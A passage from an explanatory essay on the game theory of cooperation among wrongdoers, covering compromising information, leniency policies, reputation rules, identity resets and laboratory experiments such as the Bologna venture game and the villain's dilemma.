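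The method depends on two facts about the enforcer. It must be likely to act when someone informs it, and it must be unlikely to discover the wrongdoing by itself. Suppose the bank discovers the false claims by itself with probability d. If it doesn't, a betrayed cashier gets her colleague punished with probability r. A colleague who shares faces punishment with probability d, and one who takes the loot faces it with probability d + (1 − d)r. Taking adds only (1 − d)r, so for a punishment of h he will share if

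(1 − d)rh ≥ 2.

With h = €4 and r = 60%, this holds only if d is at most one in six. The risk of discovery weakens the bond, because if he expects to be dismissed anyway, he has less to fear from the cashier. It does not make him less willing to join, because the bank might catch him whether he joins or not.

Gambetta and Przepiorka conclude that the best authorities for partners who share compromising information are bad at finding offenders but good at punishing those reported to them. A state that makes many more rules than it can police gives people plenty of offences to share. To weaken the resulting bonds, they argue, the state should look for offences more actively. Punishing fewer of the reported offenders would also weaken the bonds, but it would defeat the purpose of having the rules. Compromising information is useless between people who are immune from punishment or who answer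 to rival systems of rules, because neither can rely on an enforcer to act.

Sometimes only one side hands over compromising information. A gang may require a recruit to confess a crime, and Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale, asks new members for an embarrassing secret. The recruit takes a large risk, so membership has to offer him a lot in return. In other cases, each side holds compromising information about the other. Noel Biderman, who ran Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, advised customers to seek "mutually assured destruction" by finding a partner who was taking the same risk. Hackers later published the subscribers' details, so threatening to reveal an affair no longer had any force.

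The compromising information may concern an earlier offence or the venture itself. For example, two employees who clock in for each other can each prove that the other cheats, so their cheating gives each of them a hostage.

A secret is easier to store and hide than a person or a box of photographs. People also have more secrets than loved ones to offer as hostages, and exposing a secret punishes the person who made the promise rather than a relative, which makes the promise more credible. But unlike a hostage, a document may be copied before the holder returns it.

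### Who discloses first?

If the cashier confesses first, her colleague can tell her nothing in return, which gives him one-sided power over her. A selfish colleague may still confess, because the venture is worth €2 to him and she won't enter it otherwise. But if he could get more than €2 by blackmailing her, he would do better not to confess.

Schelling suggested a way round this difficulty in another setting. If two people have agreed to give a million dollars each to charity, whoever pays first risks being the only one to pay. They can divide the gifts into many small instalments and take turns, so that neither is ever more than one instalment ahead. The cashier could likewise start by revealing that she took a long lunch break without recording it, then wait for a similar disclosure before she mentions the petty cash. This works less well if the only secrets that matter are large ones.

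Partners can commit an offence together so that neither has to hand over compromising information first. They may also learn of each other's misdeeds by accident and then realize that either one who exposes the other risks being exposed in return.

### Why would a betrayed partner inform?

Once the cashier discovers that her colleague has run off, informing on him will not recover the money. Gambetta and Przepiorka set the cost of informing at 50 cents and the resulting penalty for the betrayer at €4. A betrayed player has lost €1, so informing would bring her loss to €1.50. If she cares only about money, she will do nothing. Her colleague can foresee this and take the loot.

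They used software to look for equilibria between two selfish players who hold such evidence against each other, and found 269. In 265 of these, at least one player stays out. In the other four, both enter and share, and each threatens to inform only after a betrayal. But none of the four is *subgame perfect*, meaning that each contains a threat that the player who made it would not want to carry out when the time came.

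The same difficulty applies to Williamson's hostages. An online summary of Williamson's article rejects its argument on the ground that the holder will destroy or return the hostage, whichever is more profitable at the time. The objection is serious if the holder cares only about money and will never deal with anyone again, but it does not apply to some ordinary hostages. The employee who sells his house and moves loses money whatever his employer does next.

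People may also want revenge. Suppose a share v of possible partners would pay 50 cents to punish a betrayer but would not punish an honest partner. A selfish guard who takes the loot can expect v × 4.5 + (1 − v) × 8.5. If v is above one half, this is less than the 6.5 from sharing. The bond formula gives the same threshold for h = 4 and w = 0, because v is the probability of punishment after betrayal.

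A moderate dislike of inequality would be enough to make a victim inform. Punishing the thief costs her 50 cents and narrows the gap between his earnings and hers by €3.50, from €9.50 to €6. This is worthwhile to her if β, her dislike of each euro of the gap, exceeds about 0.14, whereas sharing the loot in the first place requires a β above 0.21. On these assumptions, someone whose β is between these values would steal from a partner but would also pay to punish a partner who stole from him. The cashier's threat to inform on her colleague can therefore be credible even if neither of them would share without such a threat, as long as he thinks she is vengeful.

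Schelling noted that a person might pretend to want revenge, though truly vengeful people will find this easiest. A person can also pay an agent to carry out the threat. The cashier might leave the expense claims with a lawyer, with instructions to send them if her share has not arrived by Friday, but she then has to trust the lawyer.

Mutual disclosure makes informing more dangerous. If the colleague retaliates with evidence of his own, the cashier loses another €4 and ends up with −€5.50. Retaliating would cost the colleague 50 cents, so he too would need some taste for revenge.

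### Extortion by the holder

If the colleague has given the cashier evidence that could cost him €4, she can demand money for keeping quiet. He gains only €2 from an honest venture, so he should stay out of it if he expects her to demand more than that. The holder of compromising information can profit from it even if it has no resale value, so the expropriation hazard returns.

A selfish blackmailer, like a selfish victim of betrayal, has no reason to inform. If the colleague refuses to pay, informing on him costs her 50 cents and gains her nothing. He is safest with someone who would inform only after a betrayal, because someone who never informs can't deter him, and he has little reason to be honest if the other person might inform on him even when he is honest.

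Gambetta and Przepiorka consider partners who resent a person's earlier misdeeds and would punish him for them even if he shared. With a penalty of €4, a selfish player who would otherwise share stays out if more than half of his possible partners are resentful. The condition for taking part is again wh ≤ 2, where w is the share of resentful partners, since they punish him even if he shares.

If two partners hold evidence against each other, each can answer blackmail with a threat of their own. This protects them only while both have a similar amount to lose. A junior clerk and a bank director might hold equally good evidence of the same fraud, yet the director could lose far more if it were exposed. The balance may also shift after the venture ends, when one of them retires or is promoted, and neither can be sure that the other has destroyed every copy of the evidence.

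### Arrest and who should know what

An arrest can make a secret valuable to a holder who previously had no use for it. Suppose the police catch the colleague for something else, and he faces a penalty equivalent to €10. A prosecutor offers to reduce it to €4 if he gives evidence against the cashier. She can retaliate with the expense claims, which would cost him €4, but he would still come out €2 ahead, so the threat that deterred him from betraying her during the theft is no longer enough.

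One party could demand more damaging evidence from the other, who would be foolish to provide it without trusting the first party not to misuse it. Members of a larger group can limit the damage from misuse by deciding who holds information about whom.

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models this decision as a trade-off. A member who reveals evidence against himself has a reason to cooperate, because the person who holds it can punish him. But if the police catch the holder, they catch the member too. The version published in 2008 is built on the same trade-off.

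In one example, a group has four members, A, B, C and D. The group gains 1 for each member who gives someone evidence against himself, and loses 2 for each member the police catch. The police have a 25% chance of catching A directly, and the same chance of catching B. If A gives B his information, the police can also catch A through B. This adds to A's risk only when they catch B but would otherwise have missed A, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. The expected loss is therefore 0.375, which is less than the gain of 1, so A should disclose. B should give A his information for the same reason.

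C and D each have a probability of capture, β, that differs from A and B's and is at least 25%. They can exchange information with each other or give it to A and B. If they form a separate pair, the expected loss from each link is 2β(1 − β). If they give their information to A and B, it is 0.875(1 − β), because the police reach C's secret if they catch either A or B. At β = 30%, C and D should form their own pair, since the expected loss per link is 0.42, compared with 0.61 if they link to A and B. At β = 80%, the losses are 0.32 and about 0.18, so they should link to A and B. Someone the police will probably catch anyway is a poor choice to hold other people's secrets, but he adds little to his own risk by giving away his own.

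In the general model, members who run similar risks either exchange no information or form separate pairs, like the small cells of some underground movements. If the risks differ enough, the members form a hierarchy in which one or two of the safest people hold information about the most exposed. When equal scrutiny would lead a group to form pairs, the police do better if they ignore one member and watch the rest equally. The group then gives its secrets to the unwatched member, and this hierarchy works less well than the pairs would have.

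The answer changes if the police find people through the crimes they commit. In a second version of the example, a member who takes no part in the crimes is never at risk, so he can safely hold everyone's information. This gives the group a net gain of 3, compared with 0.5 for two pairs. It may explain why a crime boss would keep away from daily business, but the model makes his position easier than it would be in life. It assumes that he loses nothing by punishing a member and has no way to demand money for his silence.

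### When leniency helps wrongdoers

Prosecutors offer leniency to persuade wrongdoers to inform on each other. In *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (2006), Paolo Buccirossi and Giancarlo Spagnolo show that a badly designed offer can also help wrongdoers enforce occasional illegal exchanges, such as bribery, in which one party performs before the other.

Suppose a builder bribes an official for a permit, and the law would fine each of them €20,000. The official could keep the bribe and do nothing, because the builder would have to pay €20,000 to report him. Waiving the fine for whoever reports first solves this problem of the selfish victim, because the builder can then report a cheating official at almost no cost. The official therefore issues the permit, and the builder, expecting this, is willing to pay the bribe. Bigoni and colleagues, whom Gambetta and Przepiorka quote, observed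 something similar in an experiment on price-fixing, where subjects reported members to the authorities to punish them for breaking the agreement.

Leniency tends to have the opposite effect on partners who rely on repeated dealing, since it gives each of them a safe way to abandon the others. Even in a single exchange, the effect depends on who reports. If only cheated partners do, leniency raises q and strengthens the bond. But if the state also pays informers €5,000, a builder who already has his permit may report the official, provided he can keep the permit and does not expect to need another. That raises w, and an official who expects to be reported whether or not he delivers has no reason to take the bribe.

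## Theory: repeated dealing and reputation

An official who hopes to sell the same builder another permit next year has a reason to deliver this one, even if the builder could never report him. Game theorists call this *direct reciprocity*, in which two parties cooperate because they will meet again. Under *indirect reciprocity*, people cooperate because future partners will learn how they treated earlier ones. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes the difference as one between individual and group memory.

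### When repetition is enough

Suppose the cashier and her colleague are both selfish and can play the venture game repeatedly. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the *continuation probability*. They agree to share every time, and to stay out for good if either ever takes everything.

A guard who takes the loot gains €2 now and loses €2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), so he will share if

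2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which holds when δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.5, he can expect one more round, in which he would lose exactly what he has just gained. At δ = 0.8 he can expect four, so he would give up €8 to gain €2. Impatience has the same effect as a lower chance of meeting again. If another round is 80% likely, but he values money in that round 10% less than money now, the relevant δ is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

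The cashier's threat to stay out is easier to believe than a threat to inform. If she expects him to rob her again, she is better off at home, so carrying out the threat costs her nothing. But she might forgive him too soon, since each of them would gain €2 a round by starting again. She can deter him without staying out forever. At δ = 0.8, missing the next two ventures costs him 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.64 = €2.88, which is enough to deter him, while missing only the next one costs him €1.60, which is too little.

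One unusually large haul can also break the arrangement. If the colleague could gain €10 today by taking everything, the €8 he expects to lose later won't deter him. Raub calls this a "golden opportunity". The cashier would therefore do better to steal the money in smaller amounts.

### A known last round

Now suppose they know there will be exactly five ventures. The guard in the fifth has no future dealings to protect, so he will take everything, and neither will enter it. Nothing that happens in the fourth can then affect the fifth, so the guard in the fourth will take everything too. The same reasoning applies to the third, the second and the first, so the two never start. At δ = 0.8 the average number of ventures is also five, but they can cooperate because no venture is certain to be the last.

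Cooperation unravels this way only if each of them is sure that the other is selfish. If the cashier thinks her colleague may be someone who shares with anyone who shares with him, then even a selfish colleague has a reason to act like that until the end is near. Raub therefore distinguishes between what partners learn about each other from past encounters and the control they have over each other through the prospect of future ones.

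People who choose when to leave know which round is their last, so concern for future dealings gives them no reason to cooperate in it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, avoid this problem by assuming that nobody knows in advance when he will leave, but they mention a remedy from Steven Tadelis. If a trader can secretly sell his good name when he retires, he has a reason to keep it good until then. A thief who plans to flee abroad usually has nothing similar to sell, so he lacks this reason to cooperate.

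### What the folk theorem does and does not show

Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem* because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) summarizes it as the claim that a rational group of any size can cooperate if its members are patient enough and know enough about each other's past behaviour.

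The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Patient players can sustain almost any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure alone, which in the venture game is €4.50. Sharing every time meets this condition, but so do some very unfair bargains. In one, the cashier must always share, while a second coin toss decides whether her colleague has to share when he is the guard. She averages €4.625 and he averages €7. If she ever takes the loot, he will never work with her again. That would cost her only 12.5 cents a round, so the threat deters her only if δ is at least 16/17, or about 0.94. If both are that patient, the unfair bargain is an equilibrium, as is the fair one. Staying out forever is an equilibrium however patient they are, and the theorem does not explain how partners come to choose one equilibrium over another.

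### When partners change

The colleague can ignore the cashier's threat if he can find other accomplices who have not heard what he did. Suppose he has a new partner in each round. All of them trust people with a good name and stay out with known cheats. After a betrayal, the news reaches everyone with probability r and otherwise reaches nobody. Taking the loot still gains him €2, and with probability r it costs him €2 in every later round, so he will share if

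r × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or r ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.8, the probability r that the news spreads must be at least 0.25 to sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.5, the news must be certain to spread, and at lower values of δ even that is not enough. Experimenters can test this by making players' records public or keeping them private.

Gossip may instead reach each future partner separately. If those who hear it care only whether he has ever cheated, then after one betrayal, cheating again does him no further harm, and he does best to rob everyone who hasn't heard. A round is then worth €4.50 to him with an informed partner and €7.50 on average with an uninformed one. An honest person's round is worth €6.50. He therefore stays honest only if (3r − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2. The table compares the two cases.

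| Continuation probability (δ) | r needed if news reaches everyone or nobody | r needed if each partner hears separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 41% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 37% |

When partners hear separately, r must be above one third, however patient the thief is. Gossip works better if it includes how many people he has cheated, because he then has a reason to stop after cheating one person.

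Gossip can also be false. Suppose an honest person loses his good name after each venture with probability w, and that news again reaches everyone or nobody. A good name is then worth 2/(1 − δ(1 − w)), and he will share only if

r ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2w.

False accusations reduce both the advantage of behaving honestly and the value of the reputation that honesty protects. If 10% of honest ventures end in a false accusation, the required r at δ = 0.8 rises from 25% to 45%.

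### Cooperation without records

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sometimes cooperate even if each member knows only what has happened to them personally. Pei (2023) explains how in *Lecture 16*. Members meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. They can't recognize each other or see what happens in other meetings. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone.

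Under this *contagion strategy*, a cheat's victim cheats her next partner, who cheats his next partner, and so on. Eventually the original cheat starts to meet people who cheat him. If he is patient enough, this prospect deters him from cheating in the first place.

But the victim must also be willing to cheat her later partners in turn. When someone first cheats her, she has reason to think that almost everyone else is still cooperating. If she goes on cooperating, she slows the spread of cheating and benefits from others' cooperation for longer. Kandori's result therefore requires that the loss from cooperating with a defector be so large that she won't risk it, and in a large community the loss has to be implausibly large. A single mistake also ends cooperation permanently.

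Glenn Ellison solved part of this problem in 1994 by adding amnesties. After each round everyone sees the same random number, and when certain numbers come up, they all start cooperating again. Because this shortens punishments, victims have less reason to slow the contagion. Ellison showed that patient players can set the frequency of amnesties so that punishment still deters cheating. His version also survives small, independent mistakes.

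Neither version works if some people always defect. Ellison remarked that one such "crazy" player would ruin a contagion strategy, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general result for large anonymous groups. Suppose nobody knows exactly how many members are bad apples who always defect. If a rational member starts defecting all the time, the group behaves as it would with one more bad apple. When the number is uncertain enough, one more hardly changes how anybody else behaves, so she might as well defect. By their measure, in a very large group with one bad apple on average, her defection can shift the probability of any outcome by up to about 37 percentage points, but with 100 on average, by only about 4. Being more patient does not give her a reason to cooperate, because she can barely influence the future.

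Recognizing faces helps little. An earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), reports that cooperation still fails in groups that are too large relative to their members' patience. Members can do better by splitting into smaller groups, though they can then no longer trade with everyone else. A fixed pair also copes better with mistakes than a community does, because contagion spreads punishment to innocent people. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* concludes that community enforcement suits low-stakes dealings such as giving advice or recommending people for jobs.

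### How to judge people who refuse to help

If members can look up each other's past behaviour, they can punish only the cheat. Researchers usually study this with the *donation game*, in which a donor decides whether to give up an amount c so that someone else gains a larger amount b. In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple rule called *image scoring*, under which people help those with good reputations. Helping improves the donor's reputation and refusing damages it, whoever the recipient is.

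Image scoring also lowers the scores of people who punish. Suppose Anna refuses to help Boris, who has never helped anyone. Her score falls, so Carla refuses to help Anna, and then Carla's score falls too. To protect her score, Anna should help Boris, but then his selfishness goes unpunished. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later theoretical work, by Leimar and Hammerstein among others, which found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when people sometimes fail to help by mistake.

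Robert Sugden's *standing* rule avoids this problem. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing someone who is in good standing. Anna can therefore refuse Boris without losing her standing. But Carla now needs to know whom Anna refused and what Boris had done before.

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa systematically examined rules of this kind. Each rule labels a donor good or bad according to the donor's present label, the recipient's label and whether the donor helps. These factors produce eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and each can be combined with any of 16 ways of deciding whom to help. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight combinations, now known as the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation despite errors. All eight label a donor good for helping a good person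 and bad for refusing one, and all let a good donor refuse a bad person and stay good. They differ in the three remaining situations, such as when a good donor helps a bad person.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that all eight strategies are stable if people nearly always know each other's reputations and the weight they put on the future exceeds c/b. Someone who refuses to help a person with a good reputation saves the cost of helping, c, now and loses the benefit of being helped, b, next time, but can then restore her own reputation by helping. If help costs €1 and is worth €3, the weight must exceed one third. In simulations, learning agents that at first never helped could learn each of the eight.

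Theorists still disagree about how to judge people who deal with someone with a bad reputation. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* identifies three main rules that use the recipient's record: simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, add a rule called Staying, under which dealing with a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged.

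| Rule | Donor who refuses a bad person | Donor who helps a bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Staying | No change | No change |

For the cashier, helping a bad person would mean entering a venture with a known cheat. Under stern judging, anyone who did so would lose their good reputation. This isolates the cheat, but it also punishes a newcomer who joins him without having heard about his cheating. These rules work best when everyone agrees on who is good. People who miss or misread some events can disagree, and *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with finer scores.

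People may be better off seeing less of each other's records. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player sees a few of the partner's past actions, and a few players follow fixed habits regardless of their interests. If a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against another defector, full cooperation is impossible however many past actions players see, because partners with clean records are the most tempting to exploit. If the opposite is true, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating with partners whose sample is clean, defecting against those with two or more defections, and sometimes defecting against those with one. But cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if players see only how a partner treated people who cooperated with him, because they are then willing to defect against defectors,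 knowing that future partners won't see it.

### The price of a new name

All these rules assume that a cheat keeps the same name. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who told an online eating-disorder group false stories about herself. After the group found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group threw her out, she joined a third. Dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one is an *identity reset*.

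Let F be what a cheat loses by starting again instead of continuing under his old good name. He takes the extra €2 now and bears the cost F in the next round, if there is one, so he will share if

δF ≥ 2.

At δ = 0.8, F must be at least €2.50. If people trust strangers as readily as they trust established partners, F is zero, and he can rob a new partner whenever he guards the loot.

A group can raise F by treating newcomers badly or charging them to enter, but this also burdens honest newcomers. Membership earns them €2 a round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ), so F has to lie between 2/δ and 2/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.8, that means between €2.50 and €10. At δ = 0.5, the only possible value is €4, and when δ is below 0.5, no value works.

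Friedman and Resnick call the harsh treatment of newcomers "paying your dues". In the venture game, established players could take the loot when they guard it in a venture with a newcomer. If they always did so, a newcomer who shared would average €2.75 in the first round instead of €6.50, making F €3.75. At δ = 0.8, F can be smaller than this, so they need to take the loot only two thirds of the time. Newcomers accept this because they expect better treatment later. Similarly, when people trade cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without an established reputation has to send his card first.

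Shutting newcomers out for a few rounds would also penalize them, but it would waste more, since nobody else gains what they lose. A patient cheat could also avoid the wait by registering several names in advance and using one while the others aged.

Penalizing honest newcomers for other people's betrayals seems unfair. The group could avoid this by agreeing that everyone will stop cooperating after any betrayal. A cheat would then gain nothing by taking a new name, but a single mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people make occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than paying dues. The loss is fairly small in their model. If full cooperation is worth 1 per round and 10% of players leave after each round, the best achievable average payoff is about 0.95.

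Entry fees avoid the waste when everyone has similar resources, but they work badly when some people are much richer. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to the rich players than to the poor ones. With the example's payoffs, a fee has to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating and then paying to enter again, which is far more than the 10 a poor player can expect to earn from the game.

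Friedman and Resnick prefer to let each person have only one name in a given setting. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature appears on the hidden letter. Other players can then distrust anyone who lacks a certificate. This makes a cheat's bad record permanent without revealing his real name. However, thieves might hesitate to use an intermediary who would have a list of every applicant's real name.

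A person with a permanent name can still cheat if he can edit his record. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds that people who can erase individual entries will almost never cooperate if they live long enough. Someone who can erase today's entry can always face tomorrow's partner with the record he has now, so others can't punish him by making his future worse and can only reward him by making it better, up to a limit. In a repeated venture game, suppose a player values each later round 10% less than the one before. His future is worth between €45, if he always stays out, and €75, if he robs trusting partners whenever he can. Each time he shares, his expected future has to improve by at least €2.22, so he will share no more than about 13 times on average, however long he lives.

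Adding false entries causes the same problem if the record is also imperfect. Longer lives therefore do not always help cooperation. People with very short lives have too little future to protect, while people with very long lives spend only a tiny part of their lives earning a good record. Pei finds that in some games only people with lives of intermediate length can cooperate.

### A good name among thieves

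When the cashier asks about a possible accomplice, she may hear that he has defrauded three banks. Although this shows that he is willing and competent, by the villain's paradox he may also be more likely to rob her. She needs to know how he treated his partners, but anyone who can tell her has to admit taking part in a crime. A partner he cheated also gains little by warning strangers and may fear reprisals. According to Friedman and Resnick, even eBay users hesitated to leave bad reviews for fear of getting one in return. Online drug markets reduce the danger by letting buyers rate sellers under pseudonyms.

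Even an accurate record of honest dealing may mislead the cashier. At δ = 0.8, a selfish thief who is sure that everyone would hear of a betrayal will share a haul whenever taking it would gain him less than €8. If he has divided ten small hauls fairly, he may be honest, or he may only have valued his good name more than any of those hauls. She needn't care which is true while the hauls stay small and he plans to keep working, but it matters a great deal if the next haul is large or he is about to retire.

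Criminals who keep their dealings secret, risk arrest and have short careers can rely less on reputation. In the venture game, secrecy lowers r, while arrest and short careers lower δ. A cheat can also use the police as an excuse. After disappearing with the money, he may claim that he was in prison or that officers seized it. Suppose a thief would have a 90% chance of another venture if the police left him alone. He will share if there is at least an 11% chance that others will hear of a betrayal. If the police also have a 30% chance of catching him after each venture, whatever he does with the loot, δ falls to 0.63 and the required chance rises to 59%. If their chance of catching him is 45%, δ falls just below one half, and he will take the loot even if every other thief is certain to hear about it.

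## Laboratory experiments with people who can cheat each other

In theory, a thief who cares only about money will share the loot whenever he would lose more money than he gains by betraying his partner. Economists and sociologists test this by paying students to play games in which they can cheat each other, since nobody can adjust the penalties that real thieves face and watch how they respond.

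### Hawks and doves in Bologna

Gambetta and Przepiorka designed the venture game for an experiment on compromising information, in which 186 students at the University of Bologna played it on computers for real money. In every round the computer paired the students at random. Before learning from a coin toss who would guard the loot, each student chose to stay out, to trust the partner and share, or to trust the partner and take everything. The researchers could therefore see who would have betrayed a partner, even if that student never got to guard the loot.

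After the eight rounds of the first part, the computer labelled students "hawks" if they had chosen to take the loot at least three times and "doves" otherwise. There were 94 hawks and 92 doves. According to figures calculated from the regression tables in Gambetta and Przepiorka's supplement, hawks had planned to take the loot in a little over 60% of their decisions and doves in about 7%. The students hadn't known they would be labelled, so they had no reason to behave well to earn a good label. The doves were a mixed group, because a student who never entered would get the same label as one who always shared. Doves stayed out in almost a third of their decisions.

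Cheating earned more than cooperating in this first part. About 56% of the students' decisions to trust came with a plan to share, above the 46.7% that a cooperator needs. At that rate, if the partner also entered, a cooperator could expect about €4.87 and a betrayer about €5.87.

In the other two parts, the hawk label served as evidence of past wrongdoing. Some of the students played under a penalty rule, and the rest played without penalties. Under the rule, if both players had entered the venture, a player could pay 50 cents afterwards to make the partner lose €4, but only if the partner was a hawk whose label the player had seen.

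For nine rounds, the computer automatically showed both players' labels, as if two thieves had learned of each other's past by accident. For nine more, students decided at the start of each round whether to reveal their own labels.

### "No unless my partner chooses yes"

When two hawks had seen each other's labels and entered a venture together, each was asked whether to penalize the other. They could answer "yes", "no" or "no unless my partner chooses yes". If both gave the conditional answer, neither lost anything. If one gave it and the other said yes, both paid the penalty. A hawk who said no could lose €4 without penalizing the other in return.

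The conditional answer is automatic retaliation. It protects an honest hawk from a partner who would inform out of spite, since the partner would suffer too. To arrange the same thing at the bank, the cashier would need a lawyer who sends in her colleague's false expense claims on the day he exposes hers.

Unfortunately, the conditional answer also protects a thief. Suppose a hawk takes the loot and gives that answer. If his victim says yes, both lose €4, so the gap between them stays the same. A victim who merely dislikes inequality would therefore let him go. She would say yes only if she wanted revenge for its own sake or hoped that he had answered with a plain no.

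### What the penalty did

The table shows what hawks did when they met other hawks and both knew it, again calculated from the supplement.

| | Trust and share | Trust and take | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic labels, no penalty** | 23% | 59% | 18% |
| **Automatic labels, penalty** | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| **Both chose to reveal, no penalty** | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| **Both chose to reveal, penalty** | 67% | 17% | 17% |

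When the labels were automatic, the penalty raised sharing among hawks from 23% to 39%, but doves who met doves under the same rules shared 79% of the time. Some hawks who no longer dared to take the loot stayed at home instead of sharing it.

The more famous result is in the last row. Hawks who had both chosen to reveal their labels shared 67% of the time when they could penalize each other. Doves in the same position shared 75% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gambetta and Przepiorka concluded that the option of mutual destruction makes savvy hawks as good at cooperating as doves.

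The qualifier "savvy" matters because it leaves few decisions to analyse. Once a penalty was possible, hawks revealed their labels in only 22% of their decisions, so two hawks meeting at random would both reveal theirs about one time in twenty. The standard errors suggest that the 67% comes from about a dozen decisions, eight of them choices to share. Even if twelve different people had made these decisions independently, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Gambetta and Przepiorka would therefore probably have missed all but a very large difference from the doves.

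The hawks in the last row had also volunteered to remain punishable after playing nine rounds in which partners could penalize them, so they had probably already decided to share. The jump from 10% to 67% therefore reflects both the penalty and who chose to face it. The automatic labels avoid this problem because every hawk had to show one, so the rise of 16 percentage points in that comparison is a better estimate of how the penalty affects untrustworthy people in general.

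The cashier would not mind the self-selection. If her colleague voluntarily gives her his false expense claims, she gains a hold over him and also learns something about his intentions. Stealing the claims from his desk would give her the hold but not the information.

### Why most hawks hid

Hawks revealed their labels in 44% of their decisions when no penalty was available, twice as often as when one was. Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted the reverse, because the label could make hawks trustworthy only when there was a penalty. Doves revealed their labels about 84% of the time in both cases.

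Gambetta and Przepiorka's explanation is that people instinctively hide their misdeeds and need either training in game theory or harsh experience to see a use for them. Partners assumed that anyone who hid a label was a hawk, so hiding it did little to help a hawk's reputation. The researchers describe most of their hawks as "unsophisticated opportunists".

However, hiding also had a practical advantage, because a hidden hawk could take the loot without risking a penalty. A hawk who revealed would often face a dove who could penalize him and whom he could not penalize. The rounds with automatic labels had given hawks some reason to worry about this. In those rounds, doves planned to take the loot in 24% of their decisions when they met a hawk they could penalize, compared with 6% when they met another dove. Hawks seem to have been wary of these doves, since they stayed out in 55% of such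 meetings, compared with 7% when doves could not penalize them.

Compromising information is dangerous when it is one-sided. It raised the rate at which doves trusted and shared with hawks from 19% to about 50%, but it also drove many hawks away. It's hard to say how many of the hawks who hid had missed an opportunity and how many had understood the rules well.

### Could the labels themselves explain it?

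Hawks mostly robbed each other when there was no penalty, which suggests that solidarity doesn't explain why they cooperated when there was one. People sometimes favour members of their own group even when the grouping is arbitrary, but that should have led hawks to cooperate without a penalty as well.

People who receive a bad label might also start living up to it. Gambetta and Przepiorka checked this by comparing students just on either side of the cutoff. Students who had taken the loot three times in the first part were probably much like those who had taken it twice, but only those who had taken it three times were labeled hawks. They found no jump in later betrayal at the cutoff.

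The same analysis contains some of the best evidence for Gambetta's claim that good incentives can replace good character. A student's past behaviour was a much weaker guide to their later choices when hawks faced a penalty. Each additional time a student took the loot in the first part was associated with 0.88 more such choices in the next nine rounds without a penalty, but only 0.20 more with one.

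### The villain's dilemma

The students in Bologna could cheat each other without first doing anything wrong together. In other experiments, people did wrong together but had no reason to betray their partners. Andrighetto and colleagues describe a well-known experiment by Weisel and Shalvi in which two people earned money if they reported rolling the same number on a die. Pairs reported matching rolls far more often than expected by chance, and they lied more than people did alone.

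Andrighetto and colleagues combined the two temptations in a game they call the *villain's dilemma*. A player can stay out and earn 2 units of experimental currency, or enter and work with a partner. A first mover rolls a die and reports a number. A second mover sees the report, rolls another die and also reports a number. Their earnings depend only on what they report:

- If the two numbers match, each player earns that number.
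- If the second mover reports exactly one less than the first mover, the second mover earns the sum of both numbers and the first mover earns nothing.
- Otherwise both earn nothing.

Suppose the first mover rolls a 2 but reports a 6, and the second mover then rolls a 3. If she also reports a 6, they each earn 6 units at the experimenter's expense. If she reports a 5, she earns 11 and he gets nothing. If she truthfully reports a 3, neither gets anything.

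The first mover therefore wants a partner who will lie to the experimenter but not cheat him, which is the same problem the cashier faces. Each player earns 2 units by staying out. Two honest players would earn only 1.07 units each on average, so honest people should stay out. Selfish people should stay out too, because a selfish second mover will undercut any number above 1. The first mover's best choice is then to report a 1, which nobody can undercut, and each player earns only 1 unit.

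### Three amounts of information

The experimenters recruited 378 students in Rome and divided them into groups of six, which stayed together for 30 rounds. A shape, such as a star or a circle, identified each student. In every round, the students ranked the other members of their group as possible partners and said whether they wanted to enter. The computer then matched those who did.

The groups differed in how much their members could find out. In the first condition, a student who entered saw the number their partner had reported in the previous round, but not the partner's shape. In the second, they also saw the shape, so they could build up a record of each person they had worked with. In the third, students saw the reported number and shape of everyone in the group who had taken part in the previous round.

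| | Partner's last report | Partner's last report and shape | Public reports and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to enter | 84.0% | 81.9% | 93.7% |
| First movers who reported a 6 | 21.6% | 26.1% | 52.5% |
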